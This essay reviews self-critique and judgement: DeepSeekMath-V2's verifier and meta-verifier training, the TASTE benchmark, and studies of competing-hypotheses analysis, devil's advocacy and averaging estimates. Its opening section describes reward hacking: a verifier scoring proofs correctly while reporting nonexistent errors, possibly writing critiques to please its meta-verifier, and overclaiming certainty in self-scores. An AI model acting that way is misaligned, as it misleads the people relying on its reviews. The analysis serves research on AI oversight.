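DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train its model DeepSeekMath-V2 to review its own proofs. The training was meant to fix a problem that Shao, Luo and colleagues describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). When they asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The model could improve the proof once it had the verifier's comments, so it mainly lacked the ability or inclination to find the errors itself.

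They began by training the verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs that a model had written for contest problems. A proof scored 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound overall but had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The verifier read each proof, listed any issues and predicted a score s′. Its reward depended on how close this was to the mathematicians' score s:

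score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|.

The verifier could earn this reward with a performative critique. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it leaves out one case. A verifier that gives it 0.5 but reports a division by zero that never occurs still gets the full reward, even though its explanation would mislead the proof's author.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier, called a meta-verifier, to review the critiques. It judges whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the score. It learned this from critiques that mathematicians had rated. They then included its rating in the first verifier's reward:

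verifier's reward = format × score reward × critique quality.

The format term is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. Because the terms are multiplied together, a correct score no longer earns anything if the meta-verifier gives the critique a zero.

The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores remained just as accurate. This would be expected if the verifier had stopped reporting faults that didn't exist. However, the meta-verifier rated the critiques, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. The verifier may partly have learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier accepts, so ratings from mathematicians would be more convincing.

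### Rewarding the author for admitting errors

Shao and colleagues next trained the proof writer, starting from the trained verifier. It had to write a proof followed by a critique of that proof, including a score s′. The verifier gave the proof a score s and rated the critique. The reward was

format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × score reward × critique quality).

These examples, which assume the correct format, show what this encourages:

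| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Critique quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | any | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | any | 0 |

A model that has written a completely wrong proof gets a reward of 0.24 for accurately explaining its errors and nothing for claiming that the proof is perfect. A correct proof earns much more than an accurate critique of a wrong one, so the model has no incentive to write bad proofs in order to criticise them. It earns the most by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes.

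The reward doesn't teach the model to report how sure it is, though. Suppose a proof is either perfect or hopeless, and the model is 60% sure it is perfect. If the critique quality is the same in every case, claiming a score of 1 gives an average score reward of 0.6, while claiming 0.5 gives 0.5 and claiming 0 gives 0.4. The model should therefore claim that the proof is perfect, just as it would if it were 99% sure, so a self-score of 1 doesn't mean the model is nearly certain.

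As the model improved, its proofs became harder to check, and Shao and colleagues needed new scores to train the verifier on. They automated the scoring by generating many critiques of each proof and having the model judge several times whether each reported issue was real. If enough of the harshest critiques held up, the proof received their score. If none of the issues held up, it received a 1. The system discarded the remaining cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely.

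In quality checks, the automatic scores agreed well with experts' judgements. But if every critique misses an error, the proof gets a perfect score, and the next verifier learns to accept that kind of error. More critiques make this less likely, but they can't help with a mistake that the model never detects.

### Did the training work?

Shao and colleagues tested the finished model on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist. For each problem, it wrote 32 separate proofs and revised each one up to seven times, stopping when it gave the proof a perfect score. On average, the proofs improved substantially when the model could revise more times. This is unaided self-correction, and it fits Kamoi and colleagues' finding that self-correction can work after large-scale training.

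More rounds also mean more text, so this result doesn't show that revising was better than starting again. But the proofs the model scored highest were also much better than its average proof, which is more informative about its judgement. Extra text can't explain this difference, because the model was choosing among proofs it had already written. It therefore had a positive generation-verification gap on these problems.

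The final verifier judged quality in both of these tests. Since the proof writer started as a copy of a verifier and was trained on its scores, the two probably miss some of the same errors. Those errors would make both the proofs and the self-scores look better than they are.

Human experts graded the results of a higher-compute version of the process on three contests. It began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 critiques of each proof, or 4,096 critiques per problem. In each round, the system took the 64 best proofs and selected eight critiques of each, favouring those that reported problems. The model then wrote one revision for each pair of proof and critique. The process stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

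The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. This is stronger evidence than the refinement test because experts graded the proofs. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems the model could usually identify the real flaws in its proof.

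Requiring 64 passes makes sense if each critique has some chance of finding each flaw. If a single critique notices a particular flaw just 5% of the time, 64 independent critiques would all miss it about 4% of the time. Critiques from one model won't be fully independent, so the real miss rate is probably higher. Running 64 critiques is also far more checking than most users would pay for.

### Beyond mathematics and code

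Shao and colleagues' method depends on two features of proofs. Mathematicians can largely agree on whether a proof is sound, which gives the verifier something to learn from. Checking whether a reported error exists is also easier than finding one, which makes the meta-verifier useful. Much other work lacks these features. For example, there may be no fact that settles whether a research plan is worthwhile, at least until someone has carried it out.

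*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for experiments in AI safety. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only pairs of proposals where the researcher reported strong confidence and the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92. The paper estimates that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models, preferred it 60% of the time.

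With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%. Fable 5 scored at the upper edge of that range, and nearly all the other models scored inside it, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests. The test is too small to rank the models against one another. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers.

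Some of the difficulty may come from how the test presents the proposals. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. If those 74 pairs are part of the 92, it must have agreed on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on such pairs, models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question. Better instructions or training might reduce this bias, since it would be consistent, but 18 pairs are too few to be confident about it.

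A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If so, the test measures first impressions. A model with time to read the related work might do better, and the researchers might change their minds.

TASTE is only indirect evidence about self-critique, because the models didn't revise anything and most of them judged another model's proposals. But a model that can't tell which of two proposals experts would prefer is unlikely to know whether it has improved its own proposal by revising it. It could still catch narrower faults, such as a missing control group or a sample that is too small.

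It would also be hard to train a reviewer for this work as Shao and colleagues did. The estimated agreement among researchers was initially only 53%. Discussing the proposals and keeping only confident judgements raised it to 68%, and requiring a gap of two points brought it to 77%. Each of these steps discards data or takes experts' time, and the final labels would still contain errors that a trained reviewer could learn.

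## Has the analysis of competing hypotheses made analysts more accurate?

There is little evidence that the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has made analysts more accurate. ACH is one of the best-known structured analytic techniques that intelligence agencies teach. In the main experiment on accuracy, analysts who used ACH did no better than colleagues who worked however they liked. But most of the ACH group departed from the method, so the experiment is weaker evidence about ACH as designed. Averaging the analysts' separate judgements did reduce their errors.

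### How the techniques became expected practice

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set out the method in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. He thought analysts usually pick the answer that seems most likely, look for evidence that supports it, and stop once they find some. They overlook that most of this evidence would fit other answers too. Psychologists call the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes *confirmation bias*.

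At first, such techniques were optional for analysts. That changed after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken judgement, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Official reviews of these failures led to reforms meant to reduce bias, and the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required US agencies to use what it called "alternative analysis". SATs became a standard part of analysts' training.

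In 2009 the US government's *Tradecraft Primer*, an unclassified guide for analysts, called ACH "a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that the guide gave no evidence for this. Britain made similar reforms, and a 2013 handbook from its Ministry of Defence also recommended ACH.

### How ACH works

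Heuer's procedure has eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything that should have happened but hasn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
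4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Rank the hypotheses by trying to disprove them. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or deceptive.
7. Report how likely every hypothesis is, not only the leading one.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

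Suppose a country has moved troops to its border, and analysts want to know whether this is an exercise or preparation for an attack. A small matrix might look like this:

| Evidence | Exercise | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Troops have moved to the border | Consistent | Consistent |
| The government says it is an exercise | Consistent | Consistent |
| The army has cancelled all leave | Inconsistent | Consistent |
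| Items of evidence against | 1 | 0 |

The first two items fit both hypotheses, since a government planning an attack would probably call it an exercise. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. In step 4 the analyst removes both items. Only the cancelled leave remains, and it counts against the exercise hypothesis, so the attack hypothesis ranks first.

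Heuer counted only the evidence against each hypothesis because it is easy to compile a long list of evidence that fits almost any reasonable explanation, but hard to find evidence that clearly contradicts one. In a later version of the method, analysts rate each piece of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative ratings.

### Why counting contradictions can mislead

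ACH has no step for considering how likely each hypothesis was before the new evidence arrived (often called its *base rate*). Suppose that 90% of such troop movements have been exercises and 10% have come before attacks. Suppose also that armies cancel leave before 80% of attacks but only 40% of exercises, so cancelled leave is twice as likely if an attack is coming. Out of 100 movements, leave would be cancelled before 36 exercises and 8 attacks. The movement would therefore be an exercise in 36 of the 44 cases with cancelled leave, or about 82%, even though the matrix ranks an attack first.

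More evidence of the same strength would widen the gap between the matrix and the true probability. With three independent items, each twice as likely before an attack as before an exercise, the odds of an exercise would fall from 9:1 to 9:8, a probability of about 53%. But the matrix would show three items against an exercise and none against an attack.

An analyst could list the base rate as evidence, since Heuer defined evidence broadly. But it would add only one mark against the attack hypothesis, so in the first example the two hypotheses would tie, even though an exercise is 4.5 times as likely as an attack.

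Heuer warned that the count gives only a rough ranking. He allowed analysts to put probabilities in the cells, and he wrote, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." A careful analyst could therefore notice that exercises are far more common and overrule the count, but that would take the unaided judgement that ACH is meant to improve.

Ignoring supporting evidence can also distort the ranking. Mandel and colleagues describe one hypothesis with ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another with ratings of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH counts only the negative ratings, so it ranks the second hypothesis higher, even though almost nothing supports it. Mandel and colleagues suspect that this rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that universal claims can be disproved but never proved. For example, a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. But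 intelligence questions are usually about particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and one report rarely rules out an answer.

The ranking can even depend on how readily an analyst uses the lowest rating, −2. Suppose two analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three count more heavily against hypothesis B. Both rate each item against A as −1, for a total of −5. The first analyst rates each item against B as −2, for a total of −6, and so favours A. The second saves −2 for extreme cases and rates each item against B as −1, for a total of −3, and so favours B.

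### An early test with a naval explosion

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes a test of ACH at MITRE, a US research organisation. Twenty-four volunteers, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, judged what caused an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. They considered three explanations: a crew member rammed the powder bags into the gun too hard, friction caused a spark, or the gun captain planted a device. They read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round. Half of them, chosen at random, received a tutorial on ACH and filled in a matrix as they read.

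The researchers arranged the evidence so that the friction explanation looked weak at first but ended with the least evidence against it, by their own ratings. Confidence in friction rose from 22.9 to 31.6 points in the ACH group and fell from 30.2 to 28.5 in the other group. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, and both still gave the most points to the ramming explanation at the end.

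Cheikes and colleagues measured confirmation bias as the correlation between people's confidence in an explanation and how strongly they thought the next round of evidence supported it. Among people without experience as analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. ACH therefore seemed to reduce confirmation bias only among non-analysts, but each of the four groups had just five to seven people.

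This experiment couldn't test accuracy, because nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion. Cheikes and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Folker that used problems with known answers. It found that ACH helped intelligence analysts solve one problem but not another.

### Fifty British analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues ran a larger test with a known answer. They randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience, into two groups. One group learned ACH in a half-day session and had to use it. The other could use any approach and received the training afterwards.

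The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew what share of the population each tribe made up and how common 12 characteristics were in each, such as speaking a certain language or using social media. They also knew which of these characteristics the man had. Assuming the characteristics were independent of one another, Mandel and colleagues calculated the correct probabilities:

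| Tribe | Share of the population (%) | Correct probability for this man (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5 | 8 |
| Bango | 20 | 15 |
| Conda | 30 | 46 |
| Dengo | 45 | 31 |

Dividing each tribe's probability by its share of the population shows that the man's characteristics fit the Acanda and the Conda about equally well. He is much more likely to be Conda mainly because there are six times as many Conda as Acanda.

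| Result | ACH group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability (percentage points) | 26 | 21 |
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation with how useful each characteristic really was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The ACH group's average error was about four points larger before rounding, but the difference could be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from a two-point reduction in error to an 11-point increase, so they rule out a large benefit on this task but not a small one.

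ACH helped analysts recognise which characteristics were useful for telling the tribes apart, but it didn't make their probabilities more accurate. In the other group, analysts who were better at recognising useful evidence also tended to make smaller errors, but in the ACH group there was almost no such relationship. Mandel and colleagues, who hadn't predicted this result, speculate that ACH users lost the benefit when they added up their ratings.

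Both groups did badly, which made it harder to detect a benefit from ACH. An analyst who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe a 25% chance would have had an average error of 13.5 points, smaller than either group's. Using each tribe's share of the population as its probability would have given an error of 9.5 points.

### Correcting and averaging the judgements

Most of the analysts' probabilities added up to more than 100%, and Mandel and colleagues tested whether a statistical correction could help. For example, if an analyst gives four tribes chances of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%. The correction finds the closest set of probabilities that adds up to 100%, in this case by subtracting five percentage points from each.

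| Treatment of the judgements | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 23 |
| Corrected to the closest set that totals 100% | 15 |
| Divided by their total instead | 13 |
| Corrected to the closest set, then averaged across all 50 analysts | 9 |

After the correction, the ACH group's error was only about one point larger than the other group's, so most of the original difference came from the ACH group's higher totals. Heuer had written that ACH often leads people to see the alternatives as more likely. Analysts may have raised their estimates for the alternatives without lowering the one for their favourite, which would partly explain the higher totals.

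Most of the benefit of averaging came with just three analysts. Some of it didn't depend on the analysts' insight, because averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount. Random answers average out to about 25% for each tribe, which is closer to the truth than most single guesses. But averaging more analysts also steadily improved the ranking of the tribes, which didn't happen with random answers, so the analysts' judgements did contain useful information.

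Averaging can't remove a mistake that most of the analysts share, just as a majority vote can't remove one that most of a language model's answers share. Mandel and colleagues also tested these methods on only one problem, and an error of nine points is only slightly smaller than the error from repeating the population shares.

Mandel and colleagues cite evidence that statistical methods help with real intelligence forecasts too. Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that analysts' forecasts were underconfident, and that moving their probabilities closer to 0% or 100% removed much of this bias. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that forecasts from a classified prediction market of US analysts were substantially more accurate than the ones analysts had reached on the same questions by conventional means. Participants could see the group's combined estimate, so this advantage may not come from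 averaging alone.

### What the analysts did with the method

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the analysts' written work, which shows how far the ACH group followed its instructions. This work came from the same experiment, so their results are not a second, independent test.

| What the analysts did | ACH group (of 25) | Other group (of 25) |
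|---|---|---|
| Considered all 12 characteristics | 23 | 17 |
| Took account of which evidence was most useful | 20 | 8 |
| Checked whether changed assumptions would alter the conclusion | 15 | 1 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 | 13 |
| Chose the most likely tribe correctly | 9 | 8 |

ACH made the analysts more thorough in several ways, but far fewer of them used the base rates, as one would expect from a method with no step for doing so. On this problem, that was a serious omission.

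Only five of the 25 analysts in the ACH group followed the rule to rank the tribes by the evidence against them. Nineteen added up both supporting and contradicting evidence, and one counted only the supporting evidence. Just 11 produced the revised matrix with its evidence in order of usefulness, as instructed. Seven didn't name any future event to watch for.

Most of the group didn't carry out ACH as Heuer designed it, so the experiment tested the effect of an agency training analysts in ACH and telling them to use it, not the effect of Heuer's method. Agencies also change the method. Under the British handbook, analysts score how likely each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, then add up the scores, which removes the focus on contradictions. Dhami and colleagues mention a 2007 report that US army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated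 instructions.

Following the rules more strictly might not have improved the results. The 19 analysts who counted both kinds of evidence used more of the available information than Heuer's rule allows, and a strict count would still have left out the base rates.

Applying the ratings consistently may matter more. Only one analyst in the ACH group was consistent across all the evidence, compared with four of the nine in the other group whose ratings could be assessed. Across both groups, four of the five consistent analysts chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 inconsistent ones. Five people are too few to show that consistency led to the right choice.

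### Does ACH reduce bias?

Even if ACH doesn't improve accuracy on a short problem, it might still reduce the bias Heuer was concerned about. In *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, Whitesmith (2020) tested the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff. The 46 participants included seven intelligence professionals, and most of the rest were staff or students at King's College London. They assessed, with or without ACH, a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion.

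ACH made no statistically significant difference to how many people showed confirmation bias or gave too much weight to information because of the order in which it arrived. But the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Whitesmith calculated that a study of this size had about a 78% chance of detecting a large effect and only a 45% chance of detecting a medium one.

*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger test, in which Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case. Students with and without ACH both preferred questions that could clear the suspect, and they rated the suspect's guilt similarly. There was little confirmation bias for ACH to reduce, and only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

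The 2024 paper also reports two new experiments, neither of which tests the full ACH procedure. The first tests the layout of the ACH matrix with 161 staff and students at a British university. Participants compared two hypotheses using 12 items of evidence, which the researchers had already marked as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. Some saw a matrix in Heuer's layout, some saw one with the hypotheses down the side and the evidence across the top, and others read the same information as text.

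Overall, 56.5% chose the hypothesis that had more support but also more evidence against it, which suggests they relied on supporting evidence alone. People who saw the hypotheses down the side were less likely to choose it. Heuer's layout offered no clear advantage over plain text. The researchers suggest that reading along a row makes it easier to consider one hypothesis at a time, but they tested only small problems with two hypotheses.

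The second experiment tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets for the bias that ACH is meant to correct. The researchers inferred from participants' choices on two problems that 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied on supporting evidence, and 15% relied on contradicting evidence, as ACH recommends.

Nearly everyone who weighed both sides changed their choice when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who relied on contradicting evidence did so, but that group had only nine people. Participants also saw all the evidence at once, in a tidy matrix. An analyst who has publicly defended a conclusion for months might find it much harder to weigh both sides fairly.

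### What these experiments could have missed

Heuer thought ACH would lead analysts to consider explanations they might otherwise overlook. His example is India's 1998 nuclear tests, which surprised US intelligence after it had reported no sign that India would test soon. He argued that analysts using ACH would have listed the possibility that India was hiding its preparations, then asked whether they could expect to see any sign of those preparations.

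Participants in the battleship and tribes experiments were given all the hypotheses, so those experiments couldn't detect this benefit. The little direct evidence is unimpressive. According to Dhami and colleagues (2019), Kretz and colleagues tested 27 junior engineers, none with experience as analysts, and found that those using ACH didn't consistently come up with more hypotheses than those using two other techniques.

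ACH might also help a team find where its members disagree, since they can compare their matrices cell by cell. Dhami and colleagues discuss only one team experiment, in which nine groups of three students used a collaborative version of ACH. Confirmation bias was stronger in groups whose members began with similar beliefs. Because every group used ACH, the experiment couldn't show whether the method helped.

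Another possible benefit is an audit trail, a written record of how an analyst reached a conclusion. Even if the conclusion is no more accurate, a reviewer could use the record to find and challenge a doubtful assumption. But in the experiment with the tribes, nine of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own revised matrix. In the other group, all 16 analysts whose work allowed the comparison reached conclusions that matched their notes. If an analyst overrules the matrix without recording why, the audit trail is misleading.

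Real intelligence work also differs from a short exercise because analysts may have to assess hundreds of reports, some of them deceptive, over several months. Heuer designed the matrix partly because people can't keep so many comparisons in mind, and a one-page problem with 12 items strains memory much less. Mandel and colleagues reply that if ACH doesn't help with a simple problem, there is no compelling reason to expect it to help with a harder one. That is a reasonable challenge, but it doesn't settle whether ACH helps in longer investigations.

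The agencies themselves had done little to find out. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) interviewed managers, analysts and specialists in analytic methods in 2014 for a RAND Corporation report, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. They found that none of the agencies routinely measured how often analysts used SATs or how the techniques affected their work. The agencies graded samples of their reports for quality, but didn't look specifically at SATs or try to assess whether the reports' conclusions were accurate.

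Artner and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 63 intelligence publications. Eighteen showed some sign of an SAT, most often alternative scenarios. They identified no use of ACH, though analysts may have used it earlier in their work without saying so. The publications that used SATs generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while many of the others assumed that current trends would continue.

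This is weak evidence that SATs broaden analysts' thinking. The researchers in the pilot study knew which publications used SATs when they judged them, and analysts may have chosen the techniques for topics that already had several plausible outcomes. A scenario exercise also produces more than one outcome by design. Considering more outcomes doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate, and the researchers didn't check whether any of the forecasts came true.

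Artner and colleagues recommended larger reviews and controlled experiments under realistic conditions. No public study yet appears to have compared the accuracy of real intelligence reports written with and without ACH. Such a study would be difficult because many reports avoid precise predictions and analysts may save ACH for their hardest questions. Agencies could reduce the second problem by assigning ACH at random to similar questions, recording each analyst's probabilities and checking them once the answers are known.

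## Does assigned dissent improve human judgement?

Assigned dissent can improve group decisions, and it has a better record than analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). But many of the experiments measured the quality of a plan or the number of ideas, not whether a judgement was correct. People who sincerely disagreed also helped more than people told to object. Individuals can argue against their own estimates too, but the benefit is small and disputed.

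### Devil's advocates, red teams and competing teams

In *devil's advocacy*, a group asks one member to make the best case against its conclusion, whatever that member believes. For example, if a group of analysts has concluded that the troops on a country's border are there for an exercise, one analyst argues against that conclusion. Only that analyst's role changes, while the group's members and evidence stay the same. In a variant called *dialectical inquiry*, the critic also has to defend a rival conclusion, such as that an attack is coming.

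A *red team* is a separate group that challenges the conclusion, often by playing the opponent. Its members might act as the neighbouring country's generals, plan an invasion, and check whether the troop movements fit the plan. They can also add information if they know something the analysts don't, such as how those generals were trained.

With *competing teams*, two groups work separately on the same question and each makes its own case. They usually have the same evidence but start from different views, so the method varies the people and their assumptions more than the information.

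Most of the controlled experiments are on devil's advocacy. There seems to be very little comparable evidence on whether red teams or competing teams make intelligence judgements more accurate.

### What the experiments measured

In a typical early experiment, people received an expert's recommendation on a business problem, and some also received a critique of it. Charles Schwenk pooled the results of such experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis and found that devil's advocacy led to better performance than the expert's advice alone. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk say past research showed that both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improved on expert advice.

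Studies of assigned dissent measure "performance" in different ways. In a 1980 experiment, Schwenk and Richard Cosier scored the accuracy of people's predictions. Other researchers rated the quality of a group's reasoning. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. The groups that used devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than those that used dialectical inquiry, but took longer to write their plans. The quality of the assumptions doesn't show whether the plans would have worked.

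Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, measured whether groups of three stuck with a losing choice as they repeatedly divided money between two options. In some groups the members had wanted the same division beforehand, and in others they had disagreed. Groups were less inclined to persist with a losing choice when their members had disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. The assigned critic seems to have added to real disagreement rather than replacing it. The study didn't measure accuracy, since it can be reasonable to persist after a loss.

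Reviews agree about devil's advocacy but not about ACH. Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, assessed 12 core techniques using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. It found moderate to strong evidence for three: devil's advocacy, brainstorming and ACH. It also found that conflict tends to improve the quality of analysis, and that weighing evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, the step Heuer emphasised. A 2023 review of the same three techniques found support for devil's advocacy and brainstorming but none for ACH. The reviewer could draw on two studies that came after Coulthart's dissertation, the experiment with the four tribes and Whitesmith's study.

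Most of the evidence for devil's advocacy comes from experiments on business and group decisions, so it doesn't show how much the technique helps intelligence analysts.

### Does the critic have to mean it?

A sincere dissenter seems to stimulate more good ideas than a devil's advocate. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissent with three versions of devil's advocacy. The group knew that the advocate really held the assigned position in one version, knew that the advocate held the opposite view in another, and didn't know what the advocate thought in the third. Sincere dissent did better than all three on the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced.

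Insincerity can't fully explain this result, because even an advocate known to believe the argument did worse than a dissenter who hadn't been assigned the role. People may discount an objection once they know someone was asked to make it.

In an earlier experiment, Nemeth's group studied what people thought about when they heard an objection. The discussion partners followed scripts, so the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate gave identical arguments. The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for their original view. If this also happens outside the laboratory, a group could finish the exercise more confident in a conclusion it hadn't seriously reconsidered.

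Business Standard's *Book Extract* argues that devil's advocates often fail to press their case because, unlike real dissenters, they have little to gain by winning. It recommends giving roles to experts with different knowledge or perspectives instead, which would change the information people bring to the discussion as well as the role they play.

Assigned dissent might be more like sincere dissent if people put more effort into it. In Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm whose staff choose a stock, spend several days writing about why the choice is wrong, and have to answer questions about what they wrote. She thinks this comes close to sincere dissent. That is plausible, but we can't tell from one firm's practice how much the exercise improves its investments.

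Sincere disagreement doesn't reliably lead to better results either. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), a meta-analysis of 78 articles on disagreement about company strategy, notes that four decades of research had produced inconsistent findings.

### Considering the opposite

People can also look for reasons against their own views without a group. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this in *Considering the opposite* with two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about a social issue and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In the first, people with firm views on capital punishment read studies of whether it deters murder. The researchers told some of them to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had been the opposite.

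Asking people to imagine the opposite result reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This is probably because someone who already feels fair doesn't know what to change, while imagining the opposite result gives them a specific check to make. Materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious also reduced bias, even when people weren't told to imagine it.

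Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found something similar with anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. When experts listed arguments against the number, it influenced them less. All of these experiments measured bias. Less bias should often mean more accuracy, but not always, since the suggested number might happen to be about right.

### Why averaging two estimates can help

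Someone who makes two estimates can average them instead of choosing one, but this helps only to the extent that the errors differ. Suppose an event happened in 1800 and someone guesses 1830, 30 years too late. If their second guess is 1840, the average is 1835, which is worse than the first guess. A second guess of 1760 is also 40 years out, but it is too early, so the errors partly cancel and the average is 1795, only five years out.

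In this example, the average is more accurate than the first guess whenever the second guess falls between 1710 and 1830. A second guess before 1710 overshoots so far that the average is worse than the first guess.

The same point holds over many questions. If two sets of estimates are equally accurate and r is the correlation between their errors (assuming they don't run too high or too low overall), then

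average squared error after averaging = (1 + r)/2 × average squared error of one estimate.

If two estimates have identical errors, the correlation between those errors, r, is 1 and averaging the estimates gains nothing. If r is 0.8, averaging reduces the squared error by 10%, and if the errors are unrelated, it reduces it by half. One person's two estimates draw on much the same knowledge, so r will usually be high.

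### Assuming the first estimate was wrong

In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) tried to make the errors in a person's two estimates differ more. They asked 101 students to date 40 historical events and later asked for a second estimate of each. About half of the students simply estimated again. The others saw their first estimate and followed four steps: assume it is wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether those reasons make it too high or too low, and make a new estimate.

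| Estimate averaged with the first | On opposite sides of the truth (% of cases) | Reduction in error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A simple second estimate | 7.9 | 0.3 |
| A second estimate after assuming the first was wrong | 13.6 | 4.1 |
| Another person's estimate | 17.6 | 7.1 |

By this measure, arguing against oneself helped a little over half as much as asking someone else. It made 72% of the people who tried it more accurate and 24% less accurate.

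White and Antonakis reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* (2013) and found that the special instructions had added nothing. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the improvement on each question and then taken each person's median. Students who simply estimated again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, compared with 0.7% for students given the special instructions. Each repeated answer counted as zero improvement, and 29 of the 51 students who simply estimated again had a median improvement of zero. White and Antonakis instead compared each person's median error before and after averaging. It fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131 years.

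Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accept that the advantage depends on the measure of accuracy. But they argue that a measure needn't exclude the effects of people's reluctance to change their minds, because that reluctance is psychologically real. Still, these data give little reason to prefer the four steps to simply estimating again if the main aim is a smaller typical error.

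A newer experiment also gives the method little support. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, asked 285 people about animals, such as how long a red fox lives. People who followed the four steps made second estimates that were slightly worse than their first. The average of the two beat the first estimate about 52% of the time, compared with 53% for people who just answered again. Averaging with another person's estimate usually worked better than either method. Some comparisons between methods changed when the researchers left out the people with the largest gains and losses, so the results aren't conclusive.

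### When a second estimate makes things worse

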